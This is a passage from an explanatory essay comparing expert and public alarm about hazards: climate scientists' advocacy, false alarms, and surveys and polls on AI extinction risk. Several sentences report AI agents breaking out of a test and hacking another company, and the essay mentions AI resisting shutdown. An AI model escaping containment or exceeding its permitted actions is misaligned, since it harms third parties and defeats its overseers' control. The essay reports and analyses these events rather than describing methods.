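In this example, making experts better at spotting serious hazards helps little. It matters more how common serious hazards are and how often minor ones alarm experts. Estimating how often minor hazards alarm experts requires a count of those that experts examined and dismissed, but the lists of alleged false alarms and successful warnings leave these out.

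A second group of experts who independently reached the same view would raise the 47 percent to 75 percent. Groups that rely on the same data would raise it much less, as with the three theories about swine flu in 1976. The public's calm may be no evidence that the experts are wrong, because people may be as calm about serious slow hazards as they are about minor ones.

Nor does an alarm have to be probably right to justify action, as the sums for pandemic preparedness and the 1976 vaccine showed.

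## What speaking out costs scientists

Scientists who warn the public about a hazard may lose its trust if they overstate the danger, or be ignored if they include every caveat. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider called this the "double ethical bind" in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. He said that scientists must mention all their doubts, but that anyone who wants to reduce a danger needs news coverage, which favours scary scenarios and simple statements. Each scientist had to strike a balance between being effective and being honest, he said, adding, "I hope that means being both."

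Schneider's critics usually left out that last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon misquoted him as saying that scientists should consider "stretching the truth", and later admitted the error. Schneider recommended choosing metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and backing up short interviews with articles and books that contain the caveats. He also wanted scientists to tell audiences that what could happen, and how likely it is, are scientific questions, while what to do about it is a value choice.

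### Whether scientists should take sides

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles for scientists in *The Honest Broker* (2007). A pure scientist publishes findings and ignores policy, while a science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers. An issue advocate argues for a particular policy, and an honest broker sets out the available policies and their likely consequences so that others can choose. Pielke considers all four legitimate, but he objects to scientists who promote a policy while claiming only to report the facts.

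Scientists who only publish findings or answer questions are little help when officials ask about the wrong hazard, as British officials did before COVID-19.

In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), James Hansen argued that scientists were too cautious in public. During a court case about car emissions, a lawyer had challenged him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. Hansen could not, although the specialists he talked to in private seemed deeply worried about the ice sheets. He blamed professional incentives. After the glaciologist John Mercer warned in 1978 that warming could break up the West Antarctic ice sheet, Hansen noticed that scientists who called the warning alarmist seemed more authoritative to others. He believed they also did better at winning grants. His own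 group lost promised funding from the Department of Energy after he published a 1981 paper on the effects of burning fossil fuels.

These are one scientist's recollections, and Hansen admitted he could not see how to prove that such reticence existed. The climate scientist Michael Mann argued in a newspaper essay, excerpted in RealClimate's *If you see something say something* (2014), that scientists should speak out anyway, because if they stay out of the debate, people with a financial interest will fill the gap.

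Scientists who protest can also suffer at work. At a meeting of the American Geophysical Union in December 2022, Rose Abramoff and Peter Kalmus went on stage with a banner urging colleagues to leave the lab for the streets, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Confronting the Climate Crisis with Scientist Activism* recounts. Abramoff's employer, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, fired her soon afterwards. In Times Higher Education's *Does climate activism help or hinder an academic career?* (2023), other activists said that they had missed promotions or that students had reported them. Some, however, listed their protests as research output in grant applications.

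### Experiments on advocacy

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post by him. The six versions of the post ranged from reporting a finding to recommending a specific policy. According to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, Wilson's credibility fell only when he supported building new nuclear power plants. It did not fall when he discussed policy options, urged people to act or recommended one other policy. Participants may have objected to nuclear power more than to a scientist having a view on it.

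The experiment could have missed small losses. With about 206 people per version, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, and a lower chance for anything smaller. Simon Donner, a climate scientist who welcomed the results, warned in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) that they were not a "green light" to say anything without thinking about the consequences.

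Mild advocacy may even make scientists slightly more credible. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave 996 Dutch people a text about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version the scientist kept to the facts, and in another he told readers to get rid of their tiles and said he had removed his own. Readers found the second scientist slightly more credible, mainly because he seemed more sensitive. But average scores for all versions were between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7, and readers of the second text were no more likely to feel they should act. Most policies are more controversial than planting a garden, so the result may not apply to them.

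Protest seems to damage scientists' credibility more. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to rate two environmental scientists, one of them an activist. In the first study, with 491 people, the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other scientist gave public lectures and interviews. Participants rated the activist as slightly less competent but agreed with both scientists' messages about equally. In the second study, with 636 people, police had arrested the activist for trying to block a railway, while the other scientist only taught and did research. The activist lost much more credibility this time, and participants also had less trust in the activist's whole field.

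Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, had 2,856 Americans read about a protest against offshore oil drilling. Some read that a scientist had endorsed or joined the protest, and others read only about ordinary citizens. The scientist's involvement did not reduce trust in environmental scientists, but it also did not increase support for the protesters or opposition to drilling.

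The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Dablander and colleagues could compare a protesting scientist only with one who had endorsed the protest, so both had taken a side. Thürmer and colleagues showed each participant an activist scientist and a non-activist scientist in succession, which made the difference hard to miss. People rarely see such a contrast outside an experiment, so the larger losses are probably close to an upper limit.

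### Endorsing a candidate

In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. In the summer of 2021, Zhang told half of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and gave the other half news about the journal's visual design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023). The table shows the effects beside those of the activism experiments, measured in standard deviations.

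| What people learned | What they rated | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist attends rallies | Scientist's competence | −0.15 |
| Scientist arrested at a blockade | Scientist's expertise | −0.63 |
| Scientist arrested at a blockade | Trust in the scientist's field | −0.25 |
| *Nature* endorsed Biden (Trump supporters) | Whether *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 |
| *Nature* endorsed Biden (Trump supporters) | Whether US scientists are well informed | −0.13 |
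| *Nature* endorsed Biden (Biden supporters) | Whether *Nature* is well informed | +0.11 |

The endorsement also made Trump supporters less likely to choose articles from *Nature*. When Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants, 37 percent of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for the one from *Nature*, but only 23 percent of those who knew about the endorsement did. The journal lost trust, yet the endorsement barely changed anyone's opinion of either candidate. The effect was largest among Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to take a side.

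Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reanalysed the data and confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature*, but found weaker evidence that it spread to scientists in general.

### Practising what they preach

A scientist's private life can also affect their credibility. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber found in 2016 that Americans trusted a climate researcher much less, and were less willing to save energy themselves, if they learned that the researcher used a lot of energy. In 2019 the same team found that a large carbon footprint reduced support for the policies a scientist proposed, but that much of the lost credibility returned if the scientist had since cut back. Critics can therefore weaken a scientist's message by attacking their flights or house, although neither affects whether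 the science is right.

### What the public says it wants

Scientists have a good deal of trust to lose. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues found that most people in most countries trust scientists, with an average score of 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. They used the same survey as the study of extreme weather and climate policy. Omid Ghasemi and colleagues analysed 69,534 people's answers from that project and found that people in most of the countries trusted climate scientists slightly less than scientists in general. Rankings of individual countries are less reliable, because people in different places may interpret the questions differently.

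Worldwide, 54 percent of people support advocacy by scientists and 20 percent oppose it, according to Thürmer and colleagues. In the United States, 51 percent say scientists should take an active role in policy debates, including 67 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans. Answers here also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2021 study that van Sebille and colleagues cite, 74 percent of Americans and 70 percent of Germans thought climate scientists should advocate specific climate policies.

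People may want politicians to follow the science but still want scientists to keep out of politics. *An anchor in troubled times* reports that in September 2019, in a question about climate protests, 56 percent of Germans agreed that political decisions should be based on science. In April 2020, in a question about the coronavirus, 81 percent agreed. Germans also became more likely to say that it was not up to scientists to get involved in politics.

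### Crying wolf

When scientists raise a false alarm, people may ignore their next warning. Tornadoes provide the best test of this, because American forecasters issue many warnings and about three-quarters are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 with local false-alarm rates. After allowing for factors such as a tornado's strength, they estimated that a tornado would kill 12 to 29 percent more people where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher.

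JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues came to a different conclusion in 2019, after surveying 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they said they would take shelter. Residents also had little idea what the rate was and overestimated the accuracy of warnings. Simmons and Sutter's data on deaths are better evidence than what people say they would do, but counties with many false alarms may differ in ways that the two could not measure. In either case, false alarms do not make most people stop listening to warnings.

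Warnings may work better if they include probabilities. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people use forecasts to decide whether to treat roads against ice. Participants followed the advice somewhat less when it had often been wrong, and adding the probability of freezing improved both their trust and their decisions.

Warnings about new hazards come years apart, so influenza vaccination after the mild 2009 pandemic is a closer comparison. In France, the share of people aged 65 and over who had the seasonal flu vaccine fell from about 64 percent in 2009–10 to about 56 percent a year later, and was about 50 percent by the mid-2010s. Patrick Peretti-Watel and colleagues found that the share of French adults with unfavourable views of vaccination rose from about 10 percent in 2005 to 38 percent in 2010.

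But American vaccination against winter flu rose slightly, from about 41 to 43 percent, and uptake among older people in England hardly changed. A false alarm alone cannot explain the French result, since all three countries received much the same warning. French officials' response to the warning probably did more damage than the warning itself. The government bought far more vaccine than it used and at first bypassed family doctors in favour of special centres. Many people also worried that the vaccine had been rushed.

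### Whether experts exaggerate

Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to understate the danger, a habit they called "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, and colleagues criticise a dramatic claim that proves wrong more harshly than a cautious one. Scientists may also play down the worst cases because they think fear discourages people from acting, a possibility discussed on RealClimate. This would be the opposite of the pressure Schneider described, to win public support with frightening scenarios.

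Sea level is the strongest example. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres this century. The figures left out rapid changes in the flow of the ice sheets, which the panel said it could not estimate. Newspapers reported that the danger had shrunk. The panel's 2021 range was 28 to 101 centimetres.

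An underestimate may come from ignorance, however, so it does not prove that scientists were holding back. A difference between what they believe and what they publish would be better evidence. Hansen recalls a conference in the late 1980s where participants told a reporter that most of them would say in a secret ballot that greenhouse warming had probably begun. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues asked 22 ice-sheet experts for their own estimates. Their answers implied a likely sea-level rise of 79 to 174 centimetres by 2100 with 5°C of warming, compared with 52 to 98 centimetres for high emissions in the IPCC's 2013 report.

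Hansen's own figures show the opposite risk, that a warning may overstate the hazard. To illustrate how quickly ice loss could grow, he supposed that the ice sheets would add 1 centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that this amount would double every decade. The total by 2095 would be about 5 metres (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 centimetres). Satellite measurements suggest that the ice sheets added about 1 centimetre in the first decade and roughly the same in the second, when his assumption implied 2. He had said he could not prove the doubling time, and one decade of slower loss than he assumed does not rule out faster loss later.

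Climate scientists have been neither overcautious nor alarmist in their temperature forecasts. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 and found that 10 matched the warming that followed. The number rose to 14 when they corrected for differences between assumed and actual emissions. Even for sea level, the IPCC's 1996 report projected a rise of about 8 centimetres over 30 years, close to the 9 or so that occurred, though it underestimated how much ice sheets would contribute.

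Critics have nonetheless found exaggeration. The same 2007 assessment that left out rapid ice flow also said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim the IPCC withdrew in 2010. A more widespread problem is RCP8.5, an emissions scenario that thousands of papers have used to estimate future damage, often as "business as usual". Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in 2020 that it assumed a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that the scenario's total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 percent of the actual figure. That supports using it for the recent past, but not for the end of the century, when the assumed coal use would matter most.

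Exaggeration can also begin in a university's press office. Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases about health research from leading British universities with the papers they described. Forty percent gave readers more direct advice than the paper did, and a third overstated evidence of cause and effect. When a release exaggerated the advice, 58 percent of the news stories did too, compared with 17 percent when it did not. Scientists usually see these releases before they go out, so they could remove much of the exaggeration.

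## Who is more worried about AI, experts or the public

In most of the cases so far, scientists warned a public that was less worried than they were. With AI, the public is more worried than experts about jobs and about the technology's overall effect. Whether experts or the public worry more about catastrophe depends on which experts and which poll one chooses.

### Outlook, jobs and regulation

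The Pew Research Center asked both groups the same questions in 2024. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 experts, whom Pew found among the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

| Answer | Experts (%) | Public (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56 | 17 |
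| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15 | 51 |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76 | 24 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39 | 64 |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70 | 66 |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55 | 55 |
| Worry more that regulation will be too weak than too strict | 56 | about 60 |

Experts and the public disagreed widely on whether AI would do good, but hardly differed on misinformation, bias or regulation. Some of the public's answers show uncertainty more than fear, since a third were unsure whether AI would help or harm them. The public was not more pessimistic than experts about every job. Sixty-two percent of experts expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public.

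The experts' views differed by gender and employer. Sixty-three percent of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36 percent of the women. Given the overall share of 56 percent, these figures imply that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall share would be about 50 percent, still nearly three times the public's. Sixty percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies.

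The public has since become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). In the March poll, 55 percent also thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives.

### Researchers on extinction

Pew's table does not cover the worst outcomes. The most quoted source on those is AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. In 2023, it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues. One question was about the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer from 1,321 people was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential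 Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very high answers. If ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent, their median is 5 percent and their mean is 16.3 percent. Neither figure is a view they share, since only two of the ten answered 5 percent and none answered 16.3 percent.

The wording also mattered. Other researchers, asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10 percent, even though this cannot be more likely than AI causing such an outcome in any way. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. AI Impacts' *FAQ* stresses instead that four versions of the question all gave medians of 5 or 10 percent.

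*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. But 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of that 68 percent, or about a third of all respondents, still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. This helps reconcile the survey with Pew's, because a researcher can expect AI to benefit the country and also think it has a one-in-twenty chance of ending in disaster.

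Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the survey's framing and quotes critics who say that speculative scenarios distract from discrimination, lost privacy and harm to workers. One way to test the objection is to ask researchers about risks without suggesting any. When University College London did so, 3 percent brought up extinction, according to an unsigned blog post, Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). The post's title overstates this result, which measures how readily extinction comes to mind. A researcher who first mentions fraud or misinformation may still give extinction a 5 percent chance.

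AI Impacts published another survey in September 2026. Two months later Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, said on a Washington State television programme that the median researcher in AI Impacts' surveys saw "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" (TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026)). His figure is higher than the median answer to most of the 2023 survey questions, which counted disempowerment as well as death.

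### Catastrophes of different sizes

Journalists often quote estimates of "catastrophe" beside estimates of extinction, though "catastrophe" can mean something much smaller. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over the next five years. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may change their ratings.

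The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations carried on as they were. With practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10 percent. The average estimate for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, was 21.5 percent without new precautions.

In this study, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy. A million deaths is about one in 8,300 people worldwide, so an expert could consider a catastrophe likely and extinction almost impossible. The financial threshold is even easier to meet, since Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, and that small changes to the definitions could have moved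 some risks across the 10 percent line.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores predictions, used an even lower threshold. In May and June 2026 it asked its panels how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts and 70 percent among superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records of prediction (Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026)). In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI specialists and 0.38 percent among superforecasters.

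| Who answered | Outcome | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | No date | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment | 2100 | 25% (median), 34% (mean) |
| Delphi panel, 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
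| AI experts, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 70% (median) |

Superforecasters were less worried than the experts about extinction, but slightly more pessimistic about a disaster of a size that ordinary industrial accidents can reach.

### Which experts

The safety leaders in the table were 59 people who attended a February 2026 meeting on threats to human survival. Their median estimate is five times that of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. Developments in AI between the two surveys could explain some of the difference, but the two groups are also very different.

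Safety specialists have usually studied the arguments for catastrophe more closely than other AI experts. In a survey of about 110 AI experts published in 2025, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an advanced AI system would seek resources and avoid being shut down whatever its final goal. Those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Learning about it may have made the others worry, but it is just as possible that people who were already worried chose to read about it.

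An event at Harvard in March 2026 shows how strongly self-selection can affect the answers. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk based on a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and then answered objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist. They asked the audience for the probability of extinction or disempowerment before and after the talk. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer was already 40 to 60 percent before the talk.

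The audience may have been more alarmed about AI than other people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, so the result doesn't show that the city's residents were ten times as pessimistic as AI researchers. If one person in 20 is very alarmed about AI, and such people are 20 times as likely as others to attend a talk with that title, just over half the audience will be very alarmed. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this problem. They also told their audience to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", an assumption that was not part of the 2023 survey.

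After the talk, the median rose to 70 percent. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them. Ten experts is a small sample, and Soares had an interest in the result, but the pattern is consistent with specialists having already heard the arguments.

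Selection can also make a group look calmer than its field as a whole. Researchers who think AI is very dangerous may avoid the profession, and those who stay may prefer not to think their work could do great harm. About 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied, and no one knows whether the rest were more or less worried.

Academic researchers are also cautious by professional habit. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) is partly one academic's account of an October 2026 meeting run by FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, where some participants discussed how to stop an AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. The academics disliked such speculation. In earlier decades the field had promised too much and lost credibility, during what researchers call "AI winters". But the account also says that AI can now do so much that worrying about it takes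 little speculation.

In autumn 2026, the technology publication Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written papers on AI and found them divided. About 64 percent found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, yet 48.5 percent expected AI to have a good effect in the long run (Playtech, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 2026). Nearly 40 percent wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. With only 103 people, each figure could be wrong by about 10 points even if the sample were random.

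The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of AI causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 percent. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group declined to estimate because too little was known (Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*). Surveys that report only a median leave out people who decline to estimate, and those people may be the most candid.

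### Warnings from the laboratories

Researchers have warned publicly about the risk of extinction from AI for years. In May 2023 hundreds of them signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing this risk should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced systems. In July 2026 laboratory employees published an open letter, and that September several insiders gave personal estimates of the risk.

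The September warnings began on the 8th, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had helped to train models there and at OpenAI, and he wrote on X that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests whether its AI systems follow human intentions, agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) described Hubinger's estimate as a risk "this decade", which moves the end of the period from 2036 to 2030.

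Other estimates were higher. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026)). Spread evenly over the period each estimate covers, Hubinger's 10 percent is a risk of about 1 percent a year and Williams's 70 percent is about 33 percent a year. Both men consider the danger real, but their estimates imply very different policies.

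Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 percent risk within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026).

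Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then wrote that the industry had to slow down and promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026).

Critics object that nobody can test such forecasts. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, who said it must be possible to disprove a scientific claim. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, thought that even with a good design, making a pandemic virus would fail at many practical steps. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks control of AI by a few companies is the greater danger.

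Like the Harvard audience, people who speak out are not a random sample. The companies employ thousands of people, and a letter or a viral post does not show how many colleagues disagree or are afraid to agree. Coxon wrote that executives sounded moderate in the press but admitted their fear in private. James Hansen made a similar complaint about glaciologists. Both claims are hard to check from outside. Some of the most worried people work for the companies, and their concern still deserves some weight because they know what is being built and have money and careers to lose.

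### What the public says about extinction

Public opinion on whether AI will cause human extinction varies widely with how polls ask the question. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 Americans for Yahoo News, 53 percent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

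People probably do not mean these answers as probabilities. In the Yahoo poll, 61 percent also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, according to Android Central (2025), so at least 14 percent of respondents must have called both outcomes likely. Both could happen, since a fairly stupid machine could still do terrible damage, but most experts who fear extinction have in mind systems much smarter than people.

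The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a mean probability of 16.2 percent, so at most 32 percent of them could have answered 50 percent or more, and only if all the others had answered zero. The true share must have been well below that. If "likely" means more than 50 percent, the 53 percent in the Yahoo poll makes the public clearly more pessimistic than AI researchers. The 27 percent in the later poll also points that way, though less decisively. Safety specialists, with a median of 25 percent, may be more or less worried than the public, depending on what people mean by "likely".

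The public gives AI risk about as much priority as the experts who signed the 2023 statement do. In a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute that July, 70 percent of American voters agreed with the statement. Only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024, according to Kestin and Soares, so agreement does not simply increase with education.

Far fewer people rank AI as a top issue than worry about it. Among the voters in Jain's poll, 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI off that list, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. People's use of AI is similarly detached from their worry. In the Yahoo poll, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Using a chatbot may be compatible with fearing its successors, just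 as people drive cars while worrying about the climate.

### Public opinion after the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test at OpenAI and hacked into another company. The incident and the September warnings gave people reasons to change their minds. But Our World in Data cautions that comparable long-term data on opinion about AI is rare, and concern was already changing before that summer.

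YouGov has the longest series of polls on human extinction from AI. In 2023, 46 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race (YouGov). The figure had fallen to 36 percent by late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, and rose again in 2025 (YouGov 2025). Between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but stayed about the same among conservatives, at 45 and then 44 percent (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). This comparison doesn't show how much of the rise came in the summer of 2026. Later in September, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

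The parties were closer on the most extreme answer. Public First, a research firm, polled 2,064 Americans for *Politico* between 13 and 15 September, days after Coxon resigned. Seventeen percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, with the same share among Trump and Harris voters. Another 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Forty-eight percent wanted a pause in development and 31 percent wanted it to continue (The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026)). Support for a pause was similar in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, at roughly 45 to 51 percent in each country (IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026)). In a CBS poll the same week, most Americans worried that AI models would harm people by acting on their own, but more people wanted to slow development than to stop it (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*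 (2026)).

Opinion on the pace of AI seems to have changed much less:

| When | Pollster | "Too fast" or "too quickly" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Pew | 63 |
| May 2026 | YouGov | 71 |
| October 2026 | AP-NORC | 64 |

The February figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), the May figure from YouGov (2026), and the last from Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The polls are not strictly comparable. Pew, for example, let people say they were not sure, and 16 percent did. But a large shift in opinion over the summer should have shown up despite such differences. Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast, so the incidents may have changed what they feared more than whether they were worried. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that it was extremely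 or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, about as many as wanted it to protect workers.

It is harder to tell how long the September alarm lasted. A Russian poll in early November found that 59 percent of respondents considered fears of losing control of AI justified, with 49 percent of people under 30 and 68 percent of those over 60 holding that view (Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026)). Without an earlier Russian figure, the 59 percent could be a rise, a fall or the usual level. A fair test would repeat the September questions in the same words after several quiet months, as Gallup and Pew have done for climate change and COVID-19.

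## Whether AI risk resembles these hazards or nuclear power and chemicals

People who disagree about the danger of AI often argue from earlier scares. Some compare AI with nuclear power, which frightened the public more than it frightened most specialists, and conclude that fears about AI should be given less weight. Others compare it with climate change and ozone depletion, where specialists raised the alarm, and see no such reason to discount those fears.

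### The case for a discount

People tend to rate a hazard as riskier than its death toll suggests if it seems unfamiliar and uncontrollable, and AI seems both. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), a study of American adults, describes AI as "prototypically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability". Many people would therefore probably fear AI even if it were fairly safe.

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks experts exaggerate too. In an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he compares the fear that AI will annihilate humanity to the Y2K scare. Nobody can replay history to count how often an unlikely disaster happens, so he treats any stated probability as a measure of the forecaster's confidence. He expects these figures to be too high because vivid dangers come to mind easily and people who predict doom seem more responsible than those who stay calm.

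Other writers compare AI with different precedents. In Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI*, Amar Bhidé argues that AI resembles telephones or vaccines, which developed slowly, more than nuclear weapons. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* likens Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, to Paul Ehrlich. The economist Robin Hanson attributes fear of AI partly to prejudice against "a metal mind" and partly to fear of change, according to the excerpts in Panickssery's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023).

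Pinker considers nuclear war a real and unsolved threat, so his dismissal of AI risk depends on two arguments about the technology itself. The first is that intelligence and the urge to dominate go together in humans because of how we evolved, and a designed machine need not combine them. The second is that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would not be foolish enough to give it control without testing it. The second argument looks weaker since July 2026, when AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company.

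Specialists could call the public's fear of nuclear reactors exaggerated because they had accident records and radiation measurements to compare it with. Nobody has an equivalent estimate for an AI catastrophe. People's dread of AI is a reason to suspect that they overrate the danger, but it does not show by how much.

### The reply

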